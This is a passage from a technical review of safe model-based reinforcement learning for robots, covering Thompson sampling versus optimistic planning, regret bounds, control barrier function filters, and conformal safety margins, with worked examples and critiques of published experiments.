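Fourier features do badly when the dynamics change abruptly. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Kakade and colleagues' learner finished with a reward of about −1,000, while the same planner with the true dynamics reached about 3,000. Adding more random features hardly reduced the prediction error, which they attribute to contact with the ground. For a simulated arm and hand that had to lift a ball of unknown mass, they used the predictions of six physics simulators as features, each with different guesses about the ball. The learner succeeded within ten attempts with these features but made no progress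 with random Fourier features. Choosing the features is part of choosing the model, and here it required engineering knowledge that can't be obtained by regression.

### When moving has a price

In their 2020 pendulum experiment, Curi and colleagues found that greedy planning began to fail when motor use was penalised. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the greedy learner still succeeded in some runs, but at 0.2 only the optimistic learner succeeded.

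The robot on the line can reproduce the greedy failure. Suppose it starts 3 metres from the wall, chooses all its controls in advance, and earns a reward of 1 if it ends within 0.1 metres of the target after ten steps. The motor effort carries a penalty of 0.2. If the drift is known, the robot can aim correctly and only the noise can make it miss, so its chance of success is 25% and the trip is worth making. Averaged over the posterior, the unknown drift spreads the final position further and the chance falls to 13%, so the greedy robot stays where it is. Without the motor penalty, any chance of success would justify the trip, which is why the greedy learner does fine when the penalty is zero. This robot would soon recover because it can measure the drift while standing still, whereas a hanging pendulum provides hardly any information about how it behaves when upright.

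Thompson sampling failed in the pendulum experiment, although by this reasoning it should have worked, since it plans for one model at a time. Curi and colleagues ran further tests to find out why. Their approximate posterior was a set of five neural networks, and each draw picked one of them. The predicted rewards were low, like the actual rewards, so the planner had not been misled by an overly optimistic model. There seemed to be no way to swing the pendulum up under any of the networks drawn. With 20, 50 or 100 networks, the learner succeeded in one run out of five at a penalty of 0.1 and in none at 0.2.

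Their explanation is that a swing-up needs many favourable steps in a row. One network may predict favourable outcomes at the start of the swing and another at the end, but there may be no single network that does so throughout. H-UCRL can combine favourable errors from all of them because η changes from step to step. Thompson sampling would need 5¹⁰ networks, almost 10 million, to cover every combination of five one-step predictions over ten steps.

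Curi and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling with random and quadrature Fourier features. It failed with both at every penalty above zero, while optimistic planning succeeded with both. Zhou and colleagues use Thompson sampling with quadrature features, but their pendulum task does not expose this weakness because its cost rises smoothly with the angle, so every small improvement lowers it, and the torque has a weight of only 0.001. On two robot-arm tasks with smooth quadratic costs, Curi and colleagues found no difference between greedy, sampling and optimistic learners.

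*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok, 2024) later combined random draws with optimism. Its Gaussian-process model predicts the next state and the reward jointly, including the correlation between them. At each simulated step, the algorithm draws a reward from the upper part of its predicted distribution, then uses the expected next state given that reward. For the robot at x = 1 with u = −0.35, the predicted position is 0.65. If the drift is the only source of uncertainty, a reward one standard deviation above average corresponds to a position of about 0.60. Optimism therefore shifts the predicted state only to the extent that the state is correlated with the reward. H-UCRL, by contrast, can shift each coordinate separately, so it might predict a pendulum at a new angle without the velocity needed to get there.

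In a simulated task in which a robot collects rewards from different areas, the new algorithm came close to the best known performance within 200,000 steps. H-UCRL did not, even when it was given the true reward function, and Bayrooti and colleagues suspect that it planned for states the robot could not reach. Their results confirm that how much optimism helps depends on the task. The greedy learner matched the new algorithm in a simple maze but learned nothing useful in a harder one. The designer still has to choose how optimistic the draws are, and the best setting differed between tasks. All these experiments were simulations, and 200,000 steps is about 27 times the length of the training run for Zhou and colleagues' pendulum.

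### Which algorithm does the regret theorem cover?

LC³, the optimistic algorithm of Kakade and colleagues, came with a regret theorem in 2020. For some constant C of at most 20,

E[R_T] ≤ C·√( γ(γ + n + log T + K) · V·K·T ).

Here T is the number of episodes, K the number of steps in each and n the number of state coordinates. V is an upper limit on the average squared total cost of an episode under any allowed policy. The information gain γ, which measures how much there is to learn, is the largest expected growth of log det Σ during training. With P features of bounded size, γ is at most proportional to P, up to a logarithmic factor. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the bound is of order √(P(P + n + K)K³T), up to logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√T, so halving the guaranteed average takes four times as many episodes.

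The theorem requires that the true dynamics have exactly the form W*φ with known features and that the noise is Gaussian. The designer also has to know the noise level and the size of W*, because both determine the penalty λ. The theorem does not require the dynamics to be smooth or the states to stay within a bounded region. The most demanding assumption is that an oracle solves the NP-hard joint minimisation exactly in every episode.

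The square root of T comes from how uncertainty shrinks. For the robot, the squared uncertainty about w, relative to the noise, is about 1/N after N steps. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N grows slowly, reaching only 5.2 after 100 steps and 9.8 after 10,000. The excess cost of an episode is at most proportional to the square root of such squared errors. If the squares of T numbers add up to G, the numbers add up to at most √(T·G). Since G grows slowly here, the total excess cost grows little faster than √T.

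The proof uses optimism only to guarantee that the predicted cost of the chosen policy and model is at most J(π*, W*). Drawing the model at random does not guarantee this. The robot's lowest attainable cost under a drift w is (0.7 + w)²/2 + 0.01, which is below the true value only if the drawn drift is below the true one. When the estimate is right on average, that happens for about half the draws. Yet Kakade and colleagues ran all their experiments with Thompson sampling and MPPI. For that combination, they only conjectured that a bound on Bayesian regret should be achievable.

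Bayesian regret is regret averaged over possible machines whose true weights come from the prior. This averaging replaces the missing inequality because, given the data, the true weights and the drawn weights have the same distribution, so the lowest cost is the same on average under both. Regret on a single machine could still be much higher than the average.

Some results of this type already existed. *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proved a Bayesian bound for Thompson sampling with Gaussian processes, but it assumed that all states stay in a bounded region, which is false when the noise is Gaussian. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Posterior Sampling* (2020) gave a bound that is polynomial in the episode length when the dynamics are linear in fixed features. *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement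 Learning* (Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2023) bounded the regret in terms of a general measure of the size of the set of possible environments. *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2025) proved another sublinear bound, but only where the expected future reward changes smoothly with the state, which excludes dynamics with jumps.

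*Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest of these bounds. It proves that, with high probability, the states the learner visits stay within a region whose radius grows only logarithmically with training time. The bound therefore holds even when the noise is unbounded, and common kernels are smooth enough for it to apply. It grows with the square root of the information gain, while the bound for LC³ grows in proportion to the information gain. The two bounds cover different quantities, though, since LC³'s holds for each machine that meets the assumptions and the new one holds for the average machine.

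This largely confirms the conjecture for Thompson sampling with an exact planner, but it does not cover the algorithms that people run in practice. Flynn and colleagues assume that each model is drawn from the true posterior and that the planner finds an optimal policy for it, whereas Kakade and colleagues rescaled the draws by hand and planned with MPPI.

Zhou and colleagues state the LC³ bound for their own algorithm, although it draws its model at random. They note that a draw lies in the confidence set with high probability, but the LC³ proof requires the algorithm to choose the most favourable model in that set. A Bayesian version of the bound might be provable if their planner were exact, but it would still not account for the safety step, which changes the planner's control before the machine carries it out.

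## How is the failure bound turned into a rule for each control step?

The planner can propose a control that leads into an obstacle, but a controller that acts twenty times a second can't simulate thousands of episodes to check each alternative. Most methods therefore replace the probability with an inequality that a computer can check quickly. For the robot on the line, the inequality could require the predicted next position to be at least 0.36 metres from the wall. If the margin is wide enough, a controller that always satisfies the inequality also keeps the failure probability below α, but the inequality excludes some controls that would have been safe enough.

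### Limiting how fast safety declines

A fixed distance is enough for the robot because it can stop or reverse within one step. Most machines have too much momentum to do this. A car that is 20 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second hasn't hit anything yet, but it needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

A control barrier function handles this by limiting how fast the safety function may fall. Without noise, the condition is

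cˢ(next state) ≥ (1 − η)·cˢ(present state),

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With η = 0.2, a robot 1 metre from the wall may move to 0.8 metres, then to 0.64, and so on, without ever reaching 0. For the car, distance alone would be a poor choice of cˢ, because the condition could hold at one step and be impossible to meet a few steps later. Distance minus stopping distance works better. It is already −5 metres in the example, which correctly marks the car as lost.

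For the noisy system with a learned residual, Luo and colleagues require

cˢ(f̂(x, u) + Wφ(x, u)) − m ≥ (1 − η)·cˢ(x),

so the predicted next state has to meet the condition with a margin m to spare. They derive the margin in three steps:

1. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the probability that one coordinate exceeds p in size is at most exp(−p²/2σ²).
2. An episode has K steps and the state has n coordinates. By the union bound, the probability that any of the Kn noise values exceeds p is at most Kn·exp(−p²/2σ²). Setting this equal to α gives p = σ√(2 ln(Kn/α)).
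3. If no value exceeds p, the noise moves the state by at most √n·p. A safety function that changes by at most L per unit of distance then loses at most

m = Lσ√(2n ln(Kn/α)).

So with probability at least 1 − α, the noise never exceeds the margin. In that case, the safety function after k steps is at least (1 − η)ᵏ times its starting value, which is not negative if the episode started in a safe state.

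For the robot, L and n are both 1. With K = 300 and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.1 × √(2 ln 6000), or about 0.42 metres.

| How the margin is computed | Margin |
|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian tail, 5% per step | 0.16 m |
| Exact Gaussian tail, 5% per episode, split equally over the steps | 0.36 m |
| Formula of Luo and colleagues, 5% per episode | 0.42 m |
| The same formula, 5% for 50 episodes together | 0.50 m |

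The increase from 0.16 to 0.36 metres extends the protection from a single step to the whole episode. The other 0.06 metres comes from the exponential bound, which overstates the Gaussian tail and counts pushes away from the wall. A robot that always aimed 0.42 metres from the wall would fail in about 0.5% of episodes, a tenth of the rate the designer allowed.

This excess is small because the robot has only one coordinate. With 12 coordinates and the same noise in each, the formula gives a margin of 1.64 metres. If the wall limits only one of those coordinates, 0.36 metres would still be enough. The constant L can also inflate the margin. In the mobile-robot simulation with the round obstacle, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the safety function is the distance from the obstacle's edge, L is 1 and the margin is 0.06. The squared distance from the centre describes the same safe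 set, but it changes faster the further away the robot is. If the robot can be up to 5 units from the centre, L is 10, and the robot has to stop about 0.39 from the edge, even with η close to 1.

### Changing the planned control as little as possible

A safety filter applies the condition to whatever the planner proposes. If u* is the proposed control, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u*‖² subject to the barrier condition and the limits of the motors.

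When the condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in well under a millisecond for a few control inputs.

For the robot with a known drift w, the condition becomes

u ≥ 0.42 − w − ηx,

so the filter returns the planner's control or this lower limit, whichever is larger. Take w = 0 and η = 0.9. At x = 1 the limit is −0.48, and the planner's −0.35 passes unchanged. At x = 0.48 the planner proposes −0.09 to get closer to its target at 0.3, and the filter changes this to −0.01. The robot ends up hovering around 0.46 metres from the wall. With η = 0.5 it would hover around 0.83 metres. With η = 0.1 the filter would drive it away from its starting point, because standing still is admissible only where ηx is at least 0.42. A small η makes for a gentle approach, but in combination with a constant noise margin it also makes the robot keep a much greater distance.

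The barrier condition is usually not linear in u, because the safety function is curved and the features can depend on the control. Luo and colleagues therefore use a stricter linear condition. It leaves the learned residual out of the prediction and subtracts the absolute size of its estimated effect, as if the residual always pushed towards danger. Suppose the robot learns that the floor pushes it away from the wall by 0.1 metres per step. The exact condition relaxes from u ≥ 0.42 − ηx to u ≥ 0.32 − ηx, but the linear one tightens to u ≥ 0.52 − ηx. Any control that meets the linear condition also meets the exact one, so the safety proof still holds, but the robot has to stay further from the wall after learning of a push that should let it come closer.

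The filter also checks only one step ahead. If the target is directly behind an obstacle and the planner doesn't account for the obstacle, the planner keeps proposing to drive straight on, and the smallest correction is to slow down. The robot can then stop in front of the obstacle even though there is a way round it. Including the obstacle in the planner's cost function usually avoids this, with the filter kept as a backup.

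### Errors in the learned model

So far the margin covers only noise. If the filter uses a learned model whose prediction is off by up to ε at each step, the safety function can lose an extra Lε per step. Earlier losses shrink by the factor 1 − η each time, so the total is at most

Lε·(1 + (1 − η) + (1 − η)² + …) = Lε/η.

The theorem of Luo and colleagues permits this violation. With high probability, cˢ never falls below a negative number of order Lε/η. If the robot's estimate of the drift is wrong by 0.1 metres, the limit is 0.11 metres beyond the wall for η = 0.9 and 0.2 metres for η = 0.5. The robot would get that far only if the noise were the worst the margin covers at step after step, so typical violations would be much smaller.

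A designer who knows ε can remove the violation by adding Lε to the margin, which brings the robot's margin to 0.52 metres. Luo and colleagues instead accept the violation and assume that ε is small. They state their final theorem for all training episodes, with a failure probability of order α, although the logarithm in the margin includes the steps of only one episode. Covering all of training would require the 0.50-metre margin in the table, plus the allowance for model error.

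### When no control is admissible

A barrier function requires an admissible control in every safe state. Suppose the motor can move the robot at most 0.3 metres per step. With η = 0.9, the filter then has no solution when the robot is closer than 0.13 metres to the wall. Noise pushes a robot that hovers around 0.46 metres from the wall into this zone in about one episode in eight. The sensible response is to apply full power away from the wall, which leaves the robot at least 0.3 metres from it on average. A collision is still unlikely, but the proof no longer applies.

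Moving the boundary further from the wall would not help. The condition has to hold even if the noise pushes by 0.42 metres at every step, and the motor can offset only 0.3 metres per step, so no region is large enough. Real noise pushes in both directions and mostly cancels out, but the step-by-step condition does not account for this.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may have no solution, for example when the machine starts at the boundary and it is too late to avoid a violation. They cite Squires, Pierpaoli and Egerstedt (2018), who build the barrier function from an evasive manoeuvre that the machine can always carry out, such as a steady turn for an aircraft. A state then counts as safe only if starting the manoeuvre there would avoid a collision, so every safe state has at least one admissible control.

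### Tubes around a return plan

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to whole plans. Model predictive control plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first control and plans again. The paper's method, SafeMPC, accepts a plan only if it ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, this could be a simple controller that keeps the car near the centre of the lane at low speed.

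The difficulty is to know where a plan will end when the model is uncertain. SafeMPC surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that contains the true state with high probability:

1. Starting from the known present state, it predicts the next state with the nominal model plus a Gaussian-process estimate of the residual. The error bars of the Gaussian process give the size of the first ellipsoid.
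2. For the following step, it moves the entire ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the nominal model. It then adds the new error bars and an allowance for everything that the approximation leaves out.
3. It encloses the result in a new ellipsoid and repeats the procedure to the end of the plan.

The chain of ellipsoids forms a tube. The planner accepts only controls for which the whole tube stays within the constraints and the last ellipsoid lies inside the known safe region. If it finds no such plan at some step, the system keeps following the previous plan, which still leads back to the safe region.

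Tubes widen quickly when the robot fixes its controls in advance. If its drift is between −0.1 and 0.1, its position is uncertain by ±0.5 metres after five steps. Koller and colleagues therefore include feedback in the plan. If the robot plans to correct half of any deviation at each step, the tube's half-width grows from 0.1 to 0.15 and then to 0.175, and never reaches 0.2.

Their theorem covers all future steps with one probability, whereas the formula of Luo and colleagues needs a wider margin for longer episodes. The theorem can do this because it assumes that the dynamics are unknown but fixed, with noise only in the measurements, so error bars that are correct everywhere are correct at every step. Gaussian noise in the motion would require an extra allowance for each step and rule out a guarantee for unlimited time.

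The guarantee also assumes that the residual is smooth, in the sense that its norm under the Gaussian process's kernel is at most a known bound B. The theory uses B to set β, the multiplier on the predicted standard deviation. Koller and colleagues found that this β can be too conservative, so they set it to 2 in their experiments, which gives up the formal guarantee.

The experiments simulated an inverted pendulum, using a nominal model with too low a mass and no friction. The learner started with 25 samples from the safe region and tried to collect as much information as possible, with return plans of one to five steps. With one step, it could barely leave the safe region and soon stopped learning anything new. Four steps worked best. With five, the last ellipsoid was so large at first that few plans could fit it into the safe region, which slowed exploration. A cautious learner can therefore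 get stuck because it needs data to narrow the tube but cannot collect that data while the tube is wide. Koller and colleagues suggest varying the plan's length during training, for example by lengthening it when the current length yields little new information. They also let the learner plan a second, less cautious trajectory that shares only its first control with the return plan. This improved exploration at every length except one step.

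### Margins from simulation

A designer with a good simulator can find the margin by trial. *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) does this for chemical processes. It replaces each constraint g ≤ 0 with g + b ≤ 0, where b is a margin that process engineers call a back-off. The method first trains a neural-network policy without back-offs, then sets initial back-offs from how widely g varies across the policy's simulated runs. An outer search multiplies these back-offs by different factors, retraining the policy each time, and looks for the smallest back-offs that give the required probability of a run without violations.

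The method applies directly to a joint chance constraint, without a union bound. It therefore avoids the excess margin that a union bound adds when failures cluster in time.

A policy can do well by chance in a finite number of runs, so Petsagkourakis and colleagues use a lower confidence limit for the probability of success. For 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe, a policy may fail in at most two of 1,000 simulated runs. That confidence applies to a single policy chosen before the test. If the search tests 13 policies, the chance of accepting an inadequate one could be as high as 13%, unless the designer tests the final policy again on fresh runs.

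The method was tested on a simulated tank of cyanobacteria that produce phycocyanin, a natural colorant. The policy sets the light and the inflow of nitrate and has to keep both the nitrate level and the ratio of product to biomass below fixed limits.

| Simulator | Required success rate | Without back-offs | With back-offs | Product without | Product with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations, uncertain parameters | 99% | 51% | 100% | 0.167 | 0.163 |
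| Gaussian process fitted to 8 runs | 95% | 24% | 97% | 0.171 | 0.153 |

The back-offs reduced the yield by about 2% in one case and 11% in the other. The policies without back-offs violated constraints so often because the highest yield occurs close to the limits, just as the robot's target is close to the wall. Back-offs that are too large reduce the yield further and can leave the problem without a solution.

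The statistical guarantee is only as reliable as the simulator. A thousand runs can measure precisely how often a policy fails in the simulator, but if the simulator omits wind, the margin won't account for it.

### Checking a plan against sampled models

The scenario approach also uses simulated cases, but it requires a plan to satisfy the constraints in every case. For the robot, each scenario consists of one draw of the drift from the posterior and 300 draws of the noise. The robot picks the smallest distance from the wall that avoids a collision in all N scenarios.

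The designer can calculate how many scenarios are needed because the chosen distance depends only on the worst of the N scenarios. Its true failure probability exceeds α only if all N scenarios came from the mildest fraction 1 − α of cases, which has probability at most (1 − α)ᴺ. For α = 5%, 90 scenarios bring this below 1%. The bound holds for any noise distribution the designer can sample, even without a formula for it.

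With a known drift, 90 scenarios contain 27,000 noise values, and the largest push towards the wall is typically about 0.41 metres. This margin is almost as wide as the one from the exponential formula. It is wider than the exact margin of 0.36 metres because it has to compensate for the small number of samples.

The number of scenarios grows with the number of quantities the planner can choose. For convex problems with d such quantities, a standard sufficient number is

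N = (2/α)·(d + ln(1/δ)),

where δ is the chance that the samples mislead the planner. A plan with 300 separate controls would need about 12,000 scenarios for α = 5% and δ = 1%, which is a lot to simulate between two control steps. Obstacles that the machine can pass on either side also make the problem non-convex. For that case, Petsagkourakis and colleagues point to a more general theory that Campi, Garatti and Ramponi published in 2018. It bounds the failure probability after the optimisation.

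If the scenarios come from the posterior, the guarantee applies to the failure probability averaged over possible models, so a plan that passes the test may still be too risky on the robot's actual floor.

### Margins that shrink with data

A safety margin set for the worst-case model at the start of training soon becomes wider than necessary. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (Liu, Alan and colleagues, 2025) lets the safe set grow as the learner rules out parameter values. It assumes that the disturbance at each step has a known upper limit instead of a Gaussian distribution, so each observation rules out every parameter value that would have required a disturbance above that limit.

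Suppose the noise on the robot's line never exceeds 0.2 metres. The observed difference of 0.12 then means the drift is between −0.08 and 0.32. The four recorded differences together narrow this range to between −0.08 and 0.11. If the noise limit is correct, this range must contain the true drift, so the margin needs no allowance for the true drift falling outside it.

However, the noise limit is hard to choose. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 exceeds 0.2 about 14 times in 300 steps, and one such step could exclude the true drift. With a limit of 0.42, the same four observations leave a range from −0.30 to 0.33, about three times as wide as with a limit of 0.2. The more cautious limit also slows learning, because only observations with noise close to the limit exclude much.

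Liu and colleagues subtract a term from the barrier function that depends on the estimation error, which makes the certified safe set smaller than the estimate alone would suggest. They prove that the state stays in this set as the set changes. Their method works with any estimator that supplies a set that always contains the true parameters, a best guess from within that set, and a limit on how far the guess can jump in one update. The limit matters because their barrier function may depend on the estimate. For example, if a heavier load lengthens a vehicle's stopping distance, a sudden increase in the estimated mass could make the vehicle's position unsafe before it has moved.

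This makes the filter less cautious over time, but it doesn't settle whether an admissible control exists. Liu and colleagues assume a valid barrier function and say that designing one, or verifying that one exists, is outside the scope of their work. A designer can also set the margin from the prediction errors the machine has made, as Zhou and colleagues do.

### Who supplies the barrier function?

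When a robot must avoid a wall, its distance from the wall can serve as the barrier, but nobody can write down a formula for the states from which a walking robot can still avoid a fall. The 2022 filter of Curi and colleagues therefore learns the barrier.

The safety cost is 1 in every unsafe state and 0 in every safe one, and C(x) is its expected discounted total when a backup policy starts from x. If x is unsafe, the first step alone adds 1 to the total, so C(x) is at least 1. Every state with C(x) below 1 is therefore safe, and 1 − C(x) can serve as a safety function. This function takes momentum into account, because C(x) is already high when a car can no longer stop before hitting a wall.

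Reinforcement learning can estimate C and improve the backup policy at the same time. Curi and colleagues account for the unknown dynamics by reusing the imaginary control from their optimistic planner, this time to select the model error that raises the safety cost most. The filter then checks whether the backup policy could still take over after the proposed control.

The proof also requires the expected cost under the backup policy to fall at each step throughout the safe region, by an amount that increases with the cost. Many systems that a controller can stabilise meet this condition, but it has to be established for each machine. A learned C is also an approximation, and it is hardest to estimate near the boundary, where there is little data from the backup policy and the filter requires the most accuracy.

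### The first safe data

All these methods need a safe starting point. Luo and colleagues describe one way to collect initial data that make the model accurate for every state and control. They choose samples that make the features vary as much as possible, and show that the number of samples required grows with 1/ε⁴ when the model error ε is small. Halving the error can therefore take 16 times as many samples.

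The location of the samples is a greater obstacle than their number. For the robot whose drift changes with position, w = a + bx, the design that spreads the features most takes half of its samples at the far end of the range and half right at the wall. A robot that tries to stand still at the wall ends up on the wrong side about half the time, so the learner would have to run dangerous experiments before the safe training begins. An engineer could collect such data behind a padded wall or with the robot on a tether, but that may not be possible for a flying vehicle or a chemical reactor.

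Koller and colleagues assume less, requiring only a known controller and a region in which that controller is safe even if the model is poor. The learner collects its first data in that region and then works outwards. Nakka and colleagues likewise start with data from a known safe policy. Many machines have such a controller (a drone can hover, and a car can drive slowly), but Koller and colleagues admit that a suitable region is difficult to find for general systems.

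A learner that starts inside a small region has to extrapolate beyond it, and the error bars there depend on how smooth the dynamics are assumed to be. A sudden gust near the wall or a patch of ice beyond the test track would violate that assumption, and no data from inside the region could reveal the violation.

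## Does the assembled algorithm stay safe while it learns?

The filter of Luo and colleagues needs a known noise level to set its margin, and a limit on model error if the margin is to cover that too. Zhou and colleagues use neither number and instead derive the margin from the recorded errors of past predictions. Their algorithm combines this margin with ridge regression on Fourier features, a random draw of the weights, a path-integral planner and a barrier-function filter.

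### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction adds error bars to any predictor, using a calibration set of cases that played no part in fitting it. Suppose the robot on the line has a fitted model and takes nine further steps. Without their signs and in order of size, its prediction errors are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14 and 19 centimetres. If the designer accepts an error rate of 20%, the rule picks the error in position

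r = ⌈(9 + 1)(1 − 0.2)⌉ = 8,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The eighth error is 14 centimetres, so the next prediction gets a margin of ±14 centimetres.

This works if the ten errors (the nine recorded ones and the new one) are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them has the same probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has an 80% probability of being among the lowest eight, in which case it is at most 14 centimetres. Given exchangeability, this holds whatever the shape of the noise or the quality of the predictor, though a poor predictor leads to a wide margin.

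An error rate of 5% requires at least 19 recorded errors. With only nine, r would be 10, and since there is no tenth error, the margin would be infinite. The stated probability is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a robot that happens to record only small errors will have too narrow a margin and no way to detect this.

A controller that learns breaks the symmetry between past and future model errors in several ways. It refits its model after every episode, and its past errors influence which controls it tries next. It also moves into regions where the model is less accurate, so errors measured in the middle of the room may be a poor guide to errors at the wall.

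For data that change over time, Gibbs and Candes (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed to correct the error rate as the errors come in. The method keeps a working rate αₖ, uses it to pick the margin, and then updates it:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + κ(α − eₖ).

Here α is the rate the designer wants, κ is a small step size, and eₖ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and κ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.00475, which widens the next margin. Each success raises the rate by 0.00025, so 19 successes undo one miss.

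Adding up the updates over K steps with M misses gives

αₖ at the end = α₁ + κ(αK − M).

As Gibbs and Candes show, the working rate can never fall below −κ. Once it is negative the margin is infinite, so the next error cannot exceed it and the rate has to rise. Rearranging the sum then gives

M ≤ αK + α₁/κ + 1.

If the working rate starts at 0.05, the number of misses is at most 5% of the number of steps, plus 11. This bound holds for every sequence of errors. It still holds when the model is refitted, because the argument only requires that the margin grows and shrinks with the working rate, as *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains.

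### One training episode

Zhou and colleagues apply this rule to the barrier condition, which lets the safety function cˢ lose at most a fraction η of its value in one step. Their score is the difference between the predicted and the actual value of that condition. The present state enters both in the same way and cancels, leaving

S = |cˢ(actual next state) − cˢ(predicted next state)|.

For the robot and the wall, this is just the error in the predicted position. Suppose the robot already has a safe initial data set, as the algorithm requires, and the margin is 0.20 metres, about right for a 5% error rate when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With η = 0.9, an episode then goes as follows:

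1. The robot draws a drift from its posterior, say 0.04, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. At x = 0.48, the planner looks for the cheapest control under that drift. Planning one step ahead, it proposes u = −0.11, with a predicted next position of 0.41.
3. The filter requires the predicted position minus the margin to be at least 0.1 × 0.48. The prediction therefore has to be at least 0.248, and the control passes unchanged.
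4. The robot moves and lands at 0.33. The error of 0.08 is within the margin, so the working rate rises from 0.05 to 0.05025.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the episode ends. The robot then adds all its observations to the regression and computes new weights.

If the robot had landed at 0.15, the error of 0.26 would have counted as a miss, but the position would still have satisfied the barrier condition, which required at least 0.048. A landing at 0.03 would have breached the condition without touching the wall. Only a landing below 0 is a failure. The adaptive rule counts misses, so its count is only indirect evidence about failures.

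The main advantage of this margin is that it covers both noise and model error. If the model were wrong about the drift by a constant 0.1 metres, the recorded errors would be larger and the margin would grow from 0.20 to about 0.26 metres, even if nobody noticed the mistake. It would grow just as much if the unmodelled drift pushed the robot away from the wall, because the score ignores the sign of the error.

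At 0.20 metres, it is also much narrower than the 0.42 metres that Luo and colleagues' formula gives for this robot, but partly because it meets a weaker requirement. At this width, the filter lets the robot aim at its target of 0.3 metres at every step, and a robot that does so hits the wall in about one in three 300-step episodes.

### Results in simulation

The mobile robot of Zhou and colleagues has 300 steps to reach its goal without hitting the round obstacle. It is a single integrator, so the controls set its velocity directly. The filter uses η = 0.5 and α = 0.05, and the learned model has 200 features. The unknown residual is a drift that depends on position, and in places it is about as large as the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 100 steps, a drift of 0.01 per step would carry the robot one unit off course, while the noise would typically move it by only 0.1,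 so the drift is well worth learning.

The pendulum has to stay upright for 150 steps. Its nominal model sets both mass and length to 1.2 instead of 1, which makes the motor seem 42% weaker than it is. The safe set is an ellipse in angle and angular velocity. When the pendulum is at rest, it may lean up to 1 radian, about 57 degrees.

Zhou and colleagues tested three versions of their controller on a mobile robot and a pendulum: the planner alone, the planner with a barrier filter that has no margin, and the planner with the filter and the conformal margin. The robot avoided the obstacle only with the full version, and the pendulum stayed in its safe set only with that version.

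A filter without a margin is a weak baseline, though. Even with a perfect model, it lets the robot halve its safety value at each step until the robot is so close to the obstacle that the noise pushes it in. The comparison shows that the filter needs a margin, but not whether a conformal margin is better than a fixed one. A run with the formula of Luo and colleagues would have tested that. Zhou and colleagues also present it as an advantage that their method doesn't require Gaussian noise, but the noise in both simulations is Gaussian.

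They then ran the full version ten times for 50 episodes with each of three models and recorded the smallest safety value in all of training. One can convert these values into distances from the obstacle and, for a pendulum at rest, into angles:

| Model | Robot: smallest value | Distance from obstacle | Pendulum: smallest value | Angle at rest (limit 57.3°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.021 ± 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.34 ± 0.1 | 46.5° |
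| Random Fourier features | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.017 ± 0.007 | 56.8° |
| Quadrature Fourier features | 0.009 ± 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.009 ± 0.005 | 57.0° |

All the values are positive, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method is safe whichever model it uses. But with either set of Fourier features, the robot's smallest distance from the obstacle was less than one standard deviation of the noise. A slightly larger random push at that moment would have caused a collision. The pendulum stayed much farther from failure with the Gaussian process than with the features, so the choice of model affects the safety margin.

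For each model, the mobile robot completed 500 episodes without a collision. All ten training runs were therefore free of collisions, which shows with 95% confidence only that the risk of a collision during training is below 26%. The risk per episode is harder to bound because episodes in the same run share data and mistakes, and the early ones are probably the most dangerous. If the episodes were independent and equally dangerous, the risk per episode would be below 0.6% at the same confidence, a good result for a method that allows an error rate of 5% per step.

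Luo and colleagues had tested their fixed margin on two similar tasks. They added a single obstacle to the wind field where exploration had found the more efficient route. Their exploring learner performed about as well as a planner that knew the wind, while the version that always used the best-fitting weights made a much longer detour. They show the paths but don't report a collision rate.

Luo and colleagues used a pendulum that had to stay between −22.5 and 225 degrees, with a motor three times as strong as the one Zhou and colleagues used later. Luo and colleagues trained three learners for 50 episodes each, with 20 test trials after every episode and four random seeds. The learners were their full method, the same method without exploration, and LC³, which has no safety constraint. They also tested two planners for comparison, one with the true dynamics but no safety filter, and one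 with the filter that kept the wrong nominal model.

The full method kept to the angle limits while its reward rose during training, and it improved faster than the version without exploration. LC³ and the planner with the true dynamics both went far beyond the limits, so even a perfect model doesn't keep the system safe if nothing in the objective penalises failure. The filter with the nominal model also violated the limits, because its predictions were poor.

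These angles come from the test trials, however, and a learner is most likely to behave unexpectedly in the training episodes between them. The curves also show averages over seeds, which can hide a single violation. The simulated pendulum's equations contain no random noise, so the test mainly examines model error and provides little evidence about a margin meant to absorb noise.

### Misses, breaches and collisions

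Zhou and colleagues state in their safety theorem that, at any single step, the true barrier condition holds with probability at least 1 − α if the predicted barrier value exceeds the margin. They derive this probability from ordinary conformal prediction, which requires exchangeable errors. But they had introduced the adaptive version because errors in a changing system are not exchangeable, and that version limits only the long-run share of misses.

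The difference matters because misses can cluster. Suppose the mobile robot spends 285 of its 300 steps in open space, where the model never misses, and the other 15 beside the obstacle, where every prediction misses badly. The overall share of misses is exactly 5%, but the probability of a miss beside the obstacle is 100%.

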